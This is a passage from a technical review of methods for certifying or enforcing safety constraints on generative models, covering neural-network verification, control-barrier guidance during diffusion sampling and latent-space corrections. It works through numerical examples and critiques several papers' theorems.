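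Likelihood is a poor measure of variety, because a generator that repeated a single output could score higher than the original one. In 24 dimensions, 200 copies of the origin would have a total log-likelihood of about −4,411, while the total for 200 ordinary draws would average about −6,811.

### Verifying larger generators

Earlier work could certify much bigger networks because it covered much thinner sets of latents. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, studied the straight line between two latents. If one latent encodes a photograph of a face and the other its mirror image, the points between them decode to a head that gradually turns. Mirman and colleagues wanted to prove that a second network, trained to recognise 40 attributes such as baldness, gives the same answers along the whole line, as it should.

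Standard bounds fail here because they enclose the decoded images in a convex set, which contains every average of its members, including the pixel-by-pixel average of the two end images, a blur that looks like neither face. ApproxLine, Mirman and colleagues' verifier, follows the line itself through the network. Each layer bends the line into a chain of shorter segments, and when the chain grows too long, the verifier replaces groups of small neighbouring segments with boxes. It handled a decoder with 74,128 neurons together with a recognition network of 24,676. For the turning head, it proved that at least 32 of the 40 attributes stayed constant along the entire line.

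ApproxLine can also prove bounds on the fraction of a line that has a property. Mirman and colleagues moved a latent in the direction that adds a moustache and proved that the recognition network's answer on "no beard" stayed correct for between 83.522 and 83.528 percent of the line. These bounds are guaranteed, unlike an estimate from samples. However, a line has no volume, so an ordinary random latent has zero probability of landing on it, and a generator that drew only from the line could vary its output in just one way.

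This work also suggests an approach for cases where nobody can write safety as a formula. The verifier can bound the generator and a harm classifier together, and prove that the classifier accepts every output from a region. This would not prove that the classifier is right.

Image size was long an obstacle. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) reported that 256-by-256-pixel face images exceeded the capacity of the certification tools of the time. The 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe includes larger problems. One benchmark contains image-generating GANs with 500,000 to 68 million parameters, and some of these GANs use a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The GANs produce a camera view of a vehicle at a requested distance, and only five input numbers vary. Another benchmark lets 3,072 inputs vary, but its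 transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters. The competition's benchmark overview includes no diffusion models or text generators.

Another option is to accept a probabilistic guarantee. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) treats computing exact preimages as intractable and learns an approximate region from samples. Its method, RF-ProVe, gives high-confidence guarantees about how much of the region leads to the wanted outputs and how much of the true preimage the region covers. A generator that drew from such a region would have only a statistical bound on its failures.

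Nath and colleagues give a strict proof that does not cover the generator. They say neural networks in control loops can be verified only up to a few hundred neurons, far fewer than a modern planner has. In one test with a 756-neuron planner, the calculated bounds grew without limit even though the actual paths stayed within a bounded area. Their method therefore takes plans from a generator and verifies a small controller, typically with two layers of eight neurons, that makes the robot follow each plan. The proof covers every starting state in a given set and every disturbance up to a stated size. Plans that pass go into a library, and when the generator proposes a new plan, the robot follows the most similar one in the library.

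Of 126 plans that a diffusion model generated for a simulated quadcopter, 78.5 percent were safe when executed directly and 94.4 percent were safe with the controller. The certified plans were safe from every starting state in the set. Unlike certified guidance, this approach covers a range of starting states and the robot's motion as well as its plan. But it needs a model of how the robot moves, and it proves nothing about the latent space, so a new plan has no guarantee until the verifier has checked it.

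## Keeping the sampling path inside a safe set

Certified guidance finishes its proof before sampling begins, which restricts it to small generators and a few denoising steps. Barrier methods work during sampling, checking at each step where the sample is about to go and correcting it if necessary. They never analyse the whole network, so they can run on an ordinary image model, but they prove less. Their theorems show that the sample ends in the marked safe set (premise 2 of the argument above) if every correction meets the method's condition.

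### A safe set that shrinks

Because the starting noise almost always violates the constraint, Gadginmath and colleagues begin with an enlarged safe set and shrink it. They enlarge it by adding a relaxation ε to the barrier function:

h̃(x, t) = h(x) + ε(t)

The sampling time t runs down from T, where the sample is pure noise, to 0, where it is complete. The relaxed safe set consists of the points where h̃ ≥ 0. At t = T, ε is large enough that this set contains the sampler's random starting point. ε never increases during sampling and reaches zero at t = 0. In the simplest schedule, it falls linearly from ε₀ = max(0, −h(start)).

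At each step of length Δt, the method requires

h̃(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt) · h̃(now),

where α is a positive constant and αΔt is at most 1. The value of h̃ shows how much room the sample has before it leaves the relaxed set, and the condition lets it use up at most a fraction αΔt of that room in one step. With αΔt = 1, the sample may go right up to the edge at once. Smaller values make it slow down earlier.

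Induction shows that the final sample is safe. The choice of ε₀ makes h̃ ≥ 0 at the start. If h̃ ≥ 0 at one step, the right-hand side of the condition is a product of two nonnegative numbers, so h̃ ≥ 0 at the next step too. At the last step, ε = 0 and h̃ = h, so the final sample has h ≥ 0. The proof does not depend on the shape of the safe set, how well the network has learned or which random numbers the sampler draws.

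For example, suppose an output x is safe when x ≥ 0, so that h(x) = x, and the sampler starts at −2 and takes four steps. Then ε starts at ε₀ = 2 and falls by 0.5 per step to 0. Since h̃ ≥ 0 means x ≥ −ε, the floor for the sample rises from −2 to 0. Let αΔt = 0.5, so that each step may reduce the sample's distance above the floor by at most half. The proposed positions below include the drift and the noise.

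| Step | Floor | Lowest allowed position | Proposed position | Correction | New position | Room above floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.8 | +0.3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.6 | none | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.4 | +0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The proposal in step 3 is above the floor but still needs a correction. The sample had 0.4 of room after step 2 and has to keep at least 0.2 of it, so it can't go below −0.3. In step 4 the noise pushes the sample back, and a larger correction brings it to 0.1, which is safe.

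With many dimensions, there are many corrections that would satisfy the condition, and Gadginmath and colleagues look for the smallest. Their program estimates h̃ at the next point by assuming that h changes along a straight line with slope ∇h. If the estimate falls short of the required value by s, the smallest sufficient correction is

c = s · ∇h / ‖∇h‖²,

and if there is no shortfall, the correction is zero. Moving at right angles to the gradient doesn't change the estimate, so the smallest correction runs entirely along the gradient. In the example above, the gradient is 1 and the correction simply equals the shortfall. For a curved barrier function it is only an approximation.

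### Correcting after the noise

It matters whether the controller acts before or after the noise within a step. In step 4, suppose the drift would move the sample from −0.3 to 0 and the noise then subtracts 0.4. A controller that acts before the noise adds 0.1 to the predicted value of 0 to meet the requirement, but the noise then moves the sample to −0.3, which is unsafe. If the controller acts after the noise, it can take the full change into account and add 0.5 to −0.4 to meet the requirement.

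*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) claimed that a controller could do without this knowledge. According to its theorem, a system stays safe forever with probability one if the average rate of change of h is never below −h(x) inside the safe set. Andrew Clark, who had proposed the theorem, refuted it with So and other colleagues, using the example of a particle that moves purely at random. For h(x) = x, the average rate of change is zero, which is never below −x inside the safe set, so the condition holds. But if the particle starts at 1 and its position gains a variance of 1 per unit of time, it has about a 16 percent chance of being below zero after one unit. The condition limits only the average movement, and the particle leaves the safe set because of random variation around that average.

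So and colleagues also showed that a controller that sees only the current state can keep the system safe in continuous time if its push grows fast enough as the system approaches the boundary. If the noise has variance σ² per unit of time, a push of γσ²/h keeps the system safe with probability one when γ is at least ½. A push that grows like 1/√h also becomes infinite at the boundary, but it grows too slowly, and the system still reaches the boundary with positive probability.

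Gadginmath and colleagues cite this work for the broader claim that controllers that use only the state can't guarantee safety exactly or with probability one. The claim is too strong in continuous time, where a sufficiently steep push does guarantee safety. It is right for a sampler with a finite number of steps, because Gaussian noise added after the correction can carry the sample into any region.

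### Experiments on finished outputs

Gadginmath and colleagues tested the method on models that sample directly in the space of outputs, so the constraint applied to the sampling path without a decoder in between. In one experiment, a diffusion model generated ten seconds of motion of the Lorenz system, a set of three equations whose solutions depend very sensitively on the starting point. Each sample was the whole motion, in 1,000 time steps. The barrier function was 0.001 minus the average squared difference between the sample's velocities and those the equations prescribe.

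Unguided samples had the butterfly shape but didn't follow the equations, so a user who judged them by appearance would have missed the error. The guided sample stayed close to the true solution. Its initial noise needed a relaxation of about 16, and the corrections started large but fell almost to zero within the first 40 percent of the sampling time.

In the bedroom experiments, Gadginmath and colleagues used a 50-by-70-pixel window. Each pixel's barrier function depends only on that pixel's three colour values, so the calculation splits into 3,500 small problems that can be solved in parallel. The window appeared correctly with both 50 and 200 sampling steps, although the room around it looked worse with 50. In another test, the patch could match either of two windows. A blend of the two would have been unsafe, so the safe set had two separate pieces. The sampler produced one window or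 the other depending on the initial noise.

They also switched the corrections off at different points in the sampling, using the same random numbers each time. With the last 5 percent of the sampling time uncorrected, the window looked the same as before. With the last 30 percent uncorrected, it lost the thin bars between its panes. At 60 percent only a vague window shape remained, and at 90 percent the model drew a headboard there instead. So the corrections shape coarse features first and fine details later, as the sampling itself does.

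The robotics experiment used Push-T, a task in which a robot arm pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. A pretrained model generates short sequences of waypoints aₛ, and the constraint limits the average of ‖aₛ₊₁ − 2aₛ + aₛ₋₁‖² to 1.5. This quantity is large when the arm turns or changes speed abruptly, which can damage motors. In 100 episodes the guided model never exceeded the limit, while the unguided model exceeded it 14 times per episode on average. Both earned a mean reward of 0.92. The corrections raised the time per sample from 47 to 63 milliseconds. The constraint covers only the smoothness of the waypoints, and preventing collisions would also require a model of how the arm and the block move.

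It is tempting to read all these results as the theorem at work, but two of them can't be. Gadginmath and colleagues add a small margin c to ε₀ to avoid rounding problems, so a sample that starts in the unsafe region has h̃ = c. Applying the condition at all K steps then gives

h(final) ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᴷ · c.

With the reported α = 0.5 and a total sampling time of 1, the right-hand side is about 0.61c. In the Lorenz experiment c was 0.1, so the final h would have to be at least 0.06. But h equals 0.001 minus a nonnegative error there, so it can't exceed 0.001. For the window, c was 0.01, which requires a final h of about 0.006, but h can't exceed 0.005. No sequence of corrections could have met the exact condition at every step in these two experiments. Their final samples still satisfied h ≥ 0, but this is a measured result and doesn't follow from the theorem. A margin smaller than the tolerance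 or a larger α would remove the conflict. The Push-T settings don't have this problem, because h can be as high as 1.5 there.

### How far corrections shift the distribution

A method could satisfy any constraint by always returning the same safe image, so it also matters how much of the original model survives. Gadginmath and colleagues claim a bound on the change. They measure it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(q‖p), the average of ln(q/p) over samples from q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and infinite when q gives positive probability to an outcome that p gives none. Their bound is

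D(guided ‖ unguided) ≤ ½ · E[Σ ‖u‖²Δt / g²],

where u is the correction to the drift at each step, g is the noise level, and E is the average over guided sampling paths.

A one-step example that isn't in the paper contradicts this bound. The sampler draws a start x from the standard normal distribution and takes a single step with no drift, adding standard normal noise ξ. The unguided output x + ξ is then normal with mean 0 and variance 2. With h(x) = x and α, Δt and g all equal to 1, the condition only requires the output to be at least 0. The guided sampler returns x + ξ if that is positive and exactly 0 otherwise. Half of its outputs are therefore exactly 0, a value the unguided sampler returns with probability zero, so the divergence is infinite. But the average of u² is 1, so the divergence should be at most 0.5 under the bound.

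In this example, no sampler that is always safe could satisfy the bound, even if a little blurring removed the exact zeros. If the unguided sampler gives a set probability P, any distribution that lies entirely within that set has a divergence from the unguided sampler of at least ln(1/P). Here P is one half, so the divergence is at least ln 2, or about 0.69, which is more than 0.5.

The proof of the bound is mistaken because it compares two normal distributions whose means differ by uΔt. This would be valid if the sampler fixed u before drawing the noise. In this method, u depends on the noise, and once the noise is known, the next point is fully determined, so it can't be treated as a draw from a normal distribution with a shifted mean. The safety theorem relies on u depending on the noise, but it doesn't use the bound, so it still holds.

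Corrected samples tend to gather at the limit of what the condition allows, because the smallest correction moves a sample just far enough to meet it. In the Lorenz experiment, the final value of h was close to zero, so the sample used nearly all of the permitted error. Zhang, Papachristodoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control*, found a similar effect with projection. When they sampled points outside a disc, the projected samples mostly gathered on its rim. Such samples have little margin for errors introduced at a later stage.

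Without a valid bound, the evidence that the method preserves the model comes from measurements. Gadginmath and colleagues generated 500 bedrooms with each of four relaxation schedules and compared the area outside the window with the same area in 500 unguided bedrooms. The Vendi score, a measure of variety, fell from 7.35 to between 6.62 and 6.66. They attribute this drop of about 10 percent to the need for every guided room to suit the same window. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of images differ, was about 47 for every schedule. The choice of schedule therefore hardly matters, but they didn't compare two sets of unguided images, so it is hard to tell how large a difference 47 is.

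### What related methods prove

*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds barrier functions into the sampling process of diffusion planners. *MA-SafeDiffuser* (Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to several robots that share a space. The planner in *SafeFlowMatcher* (2025) generates a complete path with a flow-matching model and then corrects it. According to Gadginmath and colleagues, HardFlow (Li, Alim and Azizan, 2025) enforces constraints only at the end of sampling and plans its corrections one step ahead. *DiRecT* (Giaretta, Li and Azizan, 2026) does something similar for diffusion planners.

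Zhang and colleagues offer several methods. One applies projection after each step. Another, called primal-dual, penalizes violations and increases the penalty for as long as they continue. The theorems for these methods are quite different.

| Method | Proven result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gadginmath and colleagues | The final sample is safe for every sequence of noise | Every correction meets the exact condition |
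| Xiao and colleagues | The path becomes safe by the end and stays safe | The path behaves like a smooth curve, and steps are small |
| Ravish and colleagues | The joint plan becomes safe with probability one | Every correction problem has a solution, and steps are small |
| *SafeFlowMatcher* | The path enters a safe set in finite time and stays there | The result covers the corrected flow, not the first phase |
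| HardFlow | The final sample is safe up to an approximation error | The one-step plan approximates the full problem well |
| Zhang and colleagues, projection | Every intermediate sample is safe | The program can find the nearest safe point |
| Zhang and colleagues, primal-dual | Sampling converges to a local optimum that satisfies the constraint on average | The number of steps goes to infinity |
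| Giaretta and colleagues | The final plan is safe | The last optimisation problem has a solution and the program finds it |

One of the three versions of SafeDiffuser in effect used a shrinking safe set before Gadginmath and colleagues did. It subtracts an allowance from h that starts at or below the initial value of h and rises to zero. The basic version has no allowance and instead pulls unsafe waypoints back. With the simplest choice of pull, the proof only shows that a violation shrinks exponentially. A violation of 2 that shrinks at rate 1 is still about 0.04 after four units of time, and it never reaches zero.

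Gadginmath and colleagues mainly add the step-by-step proof. Xiao and colleagues reason about the velocity of the sampling path, but a path that receives fresh random noise at every instant has no well-defined velocity. Their method still came very close to its target in a maze test, where the final values of h were a few ten-millionths below zero, compared with about −0.9 or lower without corrections. They suggest computation errors as one possible cause of the small shortfall. With corrections, the planning score fell from 1.02 to about 0.8.

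The multi-robot results fall much further short of the theorem's guarantee. Ravish and colleagues simulated two, four and eight agents in a maze of 36 rooms, in runs of 700 steps. The corrected planner averaged between 9 and 71 violations per run, and the uncorrected one between 23 and 89. These counts exclude collisions between agents. Some of the violations were only close passes by a wall, which Ravish and colleagues call soft violations and count only when an agent comes within 0.09 of the wall. Their safety specification requires a distance of 0.11, so even soft violations break the constraint that the theorem covers, and the simulations can't have met all of its assumptions. By default, the algorithm corrects only the first waypoint of each plan and relies on smoothing to protect the others.

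The primal-dual guarantee is weak for a different reason. It constrains an average, so very safe samples can offset unsafe ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that if safe samples count as zero and the average violation must be zero, then the probability of a violation must also be zero. But when the method needs a smooth function, they replace the violation g, which is positive for unsafe samples, with g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). This function is slightly negative for safe samples, so safe samples can again offset unsafe ones. If 27 percent of samples had g = 1 and 73 percent had g = −1, the average would be about zero and the constraint would count as satisfied.

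### Whether to constrain the noisy steps

Giaretta and colleagues object to constraining intermediate samples at all. A plan has to avoid obstacles only once it is complete. The robot never receives the noisy versions that come before it, so forcing them to be safe restricts the sampler unnecessarily and can spoil the result. In the one-dimensional example, a path that runs from −2 through −1.8, −1.2 and −0.2 to 0.5 ends safely without any help. The rising floor would still push it 0.3 higher in the first step, and if the later movements stayed the same, it would end at 0.8 instead of 0.5.

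Their alternative uses a diffusion model's ability to predict the finished sample from a noisy one. At each step, the program finds a plan near this prediction that satisfies the constraints, then shifts the noisy sample by a scaled version of the difference between the prediction and that plan. The noisy sample itself doesn't have to satisfy the constraints.

They compared the methods in a simulated maze with added obstacles, using 100 samples for each of two layouts. Their method succeeded in 97 percent of cases on the first layout and 94 percent on the second. Projection at every step succeeded in 22 and 78 percent, and the basic version of SafeDiffuser in 4 and 0 percent. SafeDiffuser averaged 66 and 279 violations, while the planner with no constraints averaged only 46 and 104. A simulated ball had to follow each plan, so a badly distorted plan could cause violations even if its waypoints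 were safe.

These figures support the objection against methods that impose the full constraint from the beginning. They are less informative about a safe set that starts large and shrinks, which Giaretta and colleagues didn't include in this comparison. How much freedom such a set leaves depends on its schedule. Besides the straight line, Gadginmath and colleagues tried two exponential schedules and a cubic one, ε = ε₀(t/T)³. They describe the cubic schedule as tightening late, but the formula makes it tighten early. Halfway through sampling, ε has already fallen to an eighth of its initial value, and in the four-step example the floor would rise through −0.84, −0.25 and −0.03 to 0. The exponential schedules also tighten early, so none of their experiments tests a constraint that stays loose until near the end.

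Other planners mix the two approaches. *SafeFlowMatcher* describes enforcing safety only on the path the robot will execute, partly to avoid drifting away from what the model has learned. In *D-SafeMPC*, Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) guide sampling with barrier functions and have a conventional planner refine the trajectory at every denoising step. They report better safety and success rates than earlier methods on a simulated Franka robot arm, and they also tested the method on a physical arm.

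If the intermediate steps can leave the safe set, the guarantee depends entirely on the last step. In the method of Giaretta and colleagues, the last step solves an optimisation problem that allows only safe plans, so the plan is safe whenever the solver finds a solution. The earlier corrections make a solution easier to find and keep the plan closer to what the model would have produced, but the proof doesn't use them. It would also hold if the model sampled without any constraint and the solver then repaired the finished plan.

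## Approximate gradients, through noise and through the decoder

The invariance theorem for barrier methods applies only if every correction meets the method's condition, which is premise 3 of the argument. But programs usually calculate these corrections from approximate gradients. Guidance has a similar problem, because the gradient it needs depends on outputs the model hasn't generated yet.

### What exact guidance requires

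Guidance tries to sample from the model's own distribution, restricted to safe outputs. At a noisy state xₜ, many finished outputs x₀ are still possible, so the probability of a safe output is an average over all of them:

p(safe | xₜ) = ∫ p(safe | x₀) · p(x₀ | xₜ) dx₀

Exact guidance adds ∇ log p(safe | xₜ) to the direction the model already follows. Wu, Trippe and colleagues (2023) show in *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models* that a sampler given this probability at every step could draw exact samples from the restricted distribution.

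For example, suppose a model produces only two outputs, −1 (unsafe) and +1 (safe), with equal probability. Let xₜ be the output plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Bayes' rule gives

p(safe | xₜ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2xₜ/σ²)),

and the exact guidance is

∇ log p(safe | xₜ) = (2/σ²) · (1 − p(safe | xₜ)).

Without guidance, the model's best prediction of the clean output is tanh(xₜ/σ²), which lies between −1 and 1, and the sample moves in the direction (tanh(xₜ/σ²) − xₜ)/σ². Guidance changes this direction to (1 − xₜ)/σ², which points to +1 from everywhere, so the sampler behaves as if −1 had never been in the training data.

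*Exact Posterior Score Estimation for Solving Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) gives a similar formula for reconstructing an image from partial measurements. Exact guidance is proportional to the difference between two predictions of the clean output, one that uses the measurements and one that doesn't. An ordinary diffusion network supplies only the second. In the two-output example, the first prediction is 1 and the second is tanh(xₜ/σ²).

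For a real model, the average covers every output the sampler could still reach. Wu and colleagues point out that with t steps left, the average depends on t successive calls to the network. The survey *Bridging Diffusion Posterior Sampling and Monte Carlo methods* (2025) describes this average as generally intractable and the main computational bottleneck.

Increasing the guidance strength ω can distort guidance even when the estimate is perfect, and it doesn't correct a poor estimate. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that a reward applies only to the clean output, so exact guidance must average over clean outputs before taking the logarithm. Multiplying the gradient by ω afterwards gives a different result. In the two-output example, ω = 2 pulls a sample that is almost certain to be unsafe towards 3, a value the model never produces.

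### Scoring the predicted output

Many methods avoid the average by scoring a single output. The denoising network already predicts the average clean output x̂(xₜ), so the program uses

p(safe | xₜ) ≈ p(safe | x̂(xₜ)).

This takes one call to the network. Wu and colleagues note that the approximation improves as the noise decreases and can be exact at the end of sampling. It can be badly wrong earlier.

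Suppose the model again produces −1 or +1 with equal probability, but now only outputs with |x| ≤ 0.5 are safe. At xₜ = 0 the predicted output is 0, which passes the test, yet both possible outputs are unsafe. Predictions also pass at other values of xₜ near 0. About 27 percent of noisy samples have a passing prediction at σ = 1, 3 percent at σ = 0.5, and about 4 in 100,000 at σ = 0.25. Guidance based on these predictions steers early samples towards 0. As the noise decreases, either the model pulls them back to −1 or +1, or the guidance holds them at a value the model never learned to produce.

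The opposite error is also possible. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the prediction may average the two routes and run straight through the obstacle. It then fails the test and triggers a correction that the plan doesn't need, since both routes are safe.

These errors arise because the score of an average differs from the average score. With h(x) = 0.25 − x², the real outputs −1 and 1 each score −0.75, but their average, 0, scores 0.25. The two scores are equal for every distribution only when h is a straight line.

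Scoring the prediction can also produce too weak a push. Go back to the case where +1 is safe and −1 is unsafe, and let s be the slope of the log-safety score at the predicted output. The resulting guidance is

s · (1 − tanh²(xₜ/σ²)) / σ².

At xₜ = −1 and σ = 0.5 this is about 0.005s, while exact guidance is about 8. The slope s would have to be about 1,500 to make up the difference. The output is already almost certain to be −1, so a small change in xₜ hardly changes the network's prediction.

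*Are we really tilting?* (2026) proves a related result for mixtures of normal distributions, where guidance based on such estimates fails to choose between separate clusters of outputs. Within a cluster, the guidance can instead push outputs too strongly toward high reward. This happens even in simple Gaussian settings, so complicated neural reward functions can't be the only cause. The paper proposes weakening the reward on a set schedule to limit this effect, and choosing between clusters with best-of-n sampling, which generates several outputs and keeps the best.

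Guidance against harmful images has to estimate the same probability. An early example, Safe Latent Diffusion (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023), steers an image model away from a text description of inappropriate content, using the difference between the network's predictions with and without that description. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed constraining the text embedding, the vector that represents the prompt, to a safe region.

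Steering away from unsafe content is exact only with the right weight. If p(unsafe | xₜ) is the probability that the output will be unsafe, then

∇ log p(safe | xₜ) = −[p(unsafe | xₜ) / p(safe | xₜ)] · ∇ log p(unsafe | xₜ).

The correct weight is therefore the odds that the output will be unsafe. In the two-output example with σ = 0.5, these odds are about 3,000 to 1 at xₜ = −1 and 1 to 3,000 at xₜ = +1, so no fixed weight is right for both. Gadginmath and colleagues describe guidance of this general kind as a probabilistic incentive that does not certify any output.

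### Following the slope of the barrier

Barrier methods don't have to predict the finished output. They only need to know the value of the barrier function after the next step, and they usually estimate it by extending a straight line from the current point. Take h(x) = 1 − x², so that outputs between −1 and 1 are safe. At x = 0.9, h is 0.19 and its slope is −1.8. For a step of 0.105, the straight line predicts

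0.19 − 1.8 × 0.105 = 0.001,

so the step passes. But the sample lands at 1.005, where h is about −0.010.

The direction of the error depends on how h curves. Here h bends downwards, so the linear estimate is too high. The barrier function for the toy disc, which samples must stay outside, bends upwards, so the estimate is too low and the program corrects slightly too much. The window constraint of Gadginmath and colleagues bends downwards, which is riskier because the program can correct too little. The constraint subtracts a weighted squared colour difference for each pixel, so after any step its true value is below the linear estimate by that weight times the squared length of the pixel's step.

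Gadginmath and colleagues measured the largest gap between the estimated and actual barrier values in any one step of the window task. They used the same starting noise for all four relaxation schedules.

| Schedule | Relaxation left halfway through | Largest error in one step |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50 percent | 7.42 |
| Mild exponential | 32 percent | 10.04 |
| Steep exponential | 18 percent | 5.81 |
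| Cubic | 12.5 percent | 22.69 |

The definition of this error is unclear about whether it covers one pixel or the whole patch combined. Either way, the errors are large compared with the tolerance of 0.005 and the starting margin of 0.01 for each pixel. Some intermediate samples may therefore have left the relaxed safe set, even though the final samples met the constraint.

The cubic schedule tightens early, as explained above, although Gadginmath and colleagues attribute its large error to late tightening. It is also very similar to the steep exponential schedule. A quarter of the way through sampling, the cubic schedule has 42 percent of its relaxation left and the steep exponential has 44 percent. Their errors differ by a factor of nearly four, which is hard to explain by such a small difference in schedule. Each error figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain much of the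 gap.

Shorter steps reduce the error in each step, but not always the total. Suppose a sample on the rim of a disc moves a distance s along the tangent. The linear estimate of h(x) = 1 − ‖x‖² doesn't change, but the true value falls by s². Without noise, s is proportional to the step length Δt, so halving Δt quarters each error. There are then twice as many steps, so the total error halves. With random noise, the average of s² is proportional to Δt, so halving Δt only halves each error, and the total stays the same. Gadginmath and colleagues give the same orders of magnitude for a single step. They don't uniformly bound the accumulated violation, because it depends on what the network has learned.

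Shorter steps can also distort the output. The barrier condition lets the sample lose at most a fraction αΔt of its room in one step, while the noise typically moves it by an amount proportional to √Δt. When Δt is small, the corrections therefore cancel almost every random movement towards the edge but none away from it. Suppose h(x) = x, the sample starts at 0 with no drift, and the noise has a total variance of 1. With α = 0.5, the average output is about 2.5 after 50 steps and about 5 after 200, compared with 0 for the uncorrected sampler. If α increases as the steps get shorter, so that αΔt stays at 1, the average is between 0.7 and 0.8 in both cases. The window task would hide this effect, because such a push could at most make the patch match the reference more closely.

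Once a program has the drift and the noise, it can calculate the proposed next point and evaluate h there instead of relying on the linear estimate, without calling the denoising network again. In the example above, it would find that h is −0.010 and shorten the step to 0.1. If it repeated this test until the exact condition held, and returned nothing when no correction worked, premise 3 would be true for every output it returned. The algorithm of Gadginmath and colleagues applies the estimated correction and moves to the next step without this test.

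### Correcting a latent through the decoder

In latent diffusion, the safe latents are the preimage of the safe images under the decoder D. The chain rule gives the gradient for correcting a latent z:

∇_z h(D(z)) = J(z)ᵀ ∇h(D(z)),

where J(z) contains the slopes of every output value with respect to every latent coordinate. Software can calculate this product in one backward pass through the decoder.

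The one-dimensional decoder D(z) = z² shows what can go wrong. If outputs from 1 to 4 are safe, the safe latents form two separate intervals, from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2. The set of safe outputs is convex (the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set), but the set of safe latents is not. At z = 0 the output is 0, which is unsafe, and the decoder's slope is also 0, so the gradient gives no direction towards the safe latents on either side.

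Zampini and colleagues correct latents through the decoder of a pretrained Stable Diffusion model. After each noisy update, which produces a latent z′, their program looks for a latent y that minimises

g(D(y)) + ‖D(y) − D(z′)‖² / 2λ.

Here g measures how far the decoded image is from satisfying the constraint. The second term keeps the image close to the one the sampler proposed, and λ sets the balance between the two. The program runs gradient descent until g falls below a chosen tolerance, then goes on to the next denoising step. Neither the denoising network nor the decoder needs retraining.

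Zampini and colleagues state that, for convex constraint sets, they prove that every intermediate sample stays in the allowed region. Their theorem gives a weaker result:

(new distance)² ≤ (1 − 2κγ) · (old distance)² + γ²G².

The distances are from the decoded image to the constraint set, γ is the step size, G bounds the model's score, and κ depends on the constraint and the decoder. With a constant step size, the inequality implies only that the squared distance falls to about γG²/2κ, not to zero. It also has no term for the unbounded random noise in each update, so it can't, in general, hold for every draw of that noise.

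The algorithm's stopping rule gives a more direct guarantee. The program tests the decoded image itself, including after the last denoising step, so if the loop stops, the image is within the tolerance, whatever the shape of the constraint set. The theorem is mainly useful for determining whether the loop will stop.

This distinction matters in the first experiment by Zampini and colleagues, which generated images of porous materials. They measured porosity as the number of pixels with negative values, and the program found the nearest image with the required number by sorting the pixels. The set of images with that number isn't convex, although the paper calls the problem convex and presents that as the basis for a certificate. For example, if exactly one of two pixels must be negative, (−1, 0.5) and (0.5, −1) both qualify, but their average, (−0.25, −0.25), has two negative pixels. The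 sorting method and the test on the decoded image still work because neither relies on convexity.

None of the corrected samples missed the target porosity by more than 10 percent, compared with 68.4 percent of samples from a model given the target as a text prompt. A method that projects directly in pixel space also had no such misses, so the main benefit of working in latent space was image quality. The Fréchet inception distance from real images was 13.5 for the latent method and 30.7 for the pixel-space method.

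In the second experiment, Zampini and colleagues designed materials that deform in a prescribed way under pressure. Only an engineering simulator could test this constraint, and it provided no gradients, so they simulated 10 slightly altered versions of each design and estimated a gradient from the results. In one example, the squared error fell from 179.5 to 1.2 over a few corrections. Overall, the average error was 1.4, compared with 6.4 for a specialised earlier method, and 5 percent of the designs were physically invalid, down from 20 percent.

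For the copyright experiment, Zampini and colleagues trained an image model on the cartoon mice Jerry and Mickey Mouse and used a classifier to try to keep it from drawing Mickey. When the classifier gave a high probability of Mickey, the program moved the sample towards the centre of the Jerry cluster in the classifier's internal features. The model still drew Mickey in 10 percent of images, down from 33 percent without the correction. They consider this consistent with the classifier's accuracy. A successful correction ensures only that the image passes the classifier, so the image may still show Mickey.

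Zampini and colleagues warned in an earlier version of their paper that the correction isn't generally a projection in latent space, because the nearest acceptable image may not come from the nearest acceptable latent. In the later version, they treat the correction and a latent-space projection as equivalent if the latent space is smooth enough. Otherwise, the correction may move the latent further than necessary, but the test on the decoded image is still valid.

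### Why the window came out blurred

Gadginmath and colleagues also tried to correct latents through a decoder, but their constraint failed. They prompted Stable Diffusion v1.5 for a rustic bedroom and required a given window to appear in one corner. A distinct region appeared in the right place, but it was blurred, had the wrong colours and blended into the surrounding scene. In pixel space, the same method had reproduced the window.

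They attribute this to the decoder, arguing that satisfying the constraint in latent space doesn't ensure the same precision in the image, because different latents can decode to similar images and reconstruction isn't perfect. But their barrier function in this experiment was h(D(z)), which scores the decoded image. If its final value had been zero or more for every pixel, the image would have contained the window to within the tolerance. Two latents can also share an output without either being unsafe. With the decoder D(z) = z², 1.5 and −1.5 both decode to 2.25, and both are safe because 2.25 is safe. Reconstruction error would matter if the constraint applied to an original image before encoding, but here it applied to the decoder's output.

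The blur therefore means the final latent was outside the preimage. The corrections didn't meet their condition, so premise 3 failed rather than premise 4.

One possible cause is the gradient, because the combined function h(D(z)) can curve much more sharply than h alone, which makes the straight-line estimate worse. The method also decodes noisy latents, but its decoder was trained on latents of real images, so the gradients early in sampling may poorly indicate how to correct the final image. The method makes only one estimated correction per step, whereas the program of Zampini and colleagues repeats its correction until the decoded image passes.

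The pixel constraints may also conflict with each other. The program can solve them separately in pixel space, but changing one latent coordinate alters many pixels, so a change that brings one pixel closer to meeting its constraint can move a neighbouring pixel further from meeting its own. The proof that a suitable correction always exists covers a single constraint and doesn't automatically extend to thousands that share coordinates.

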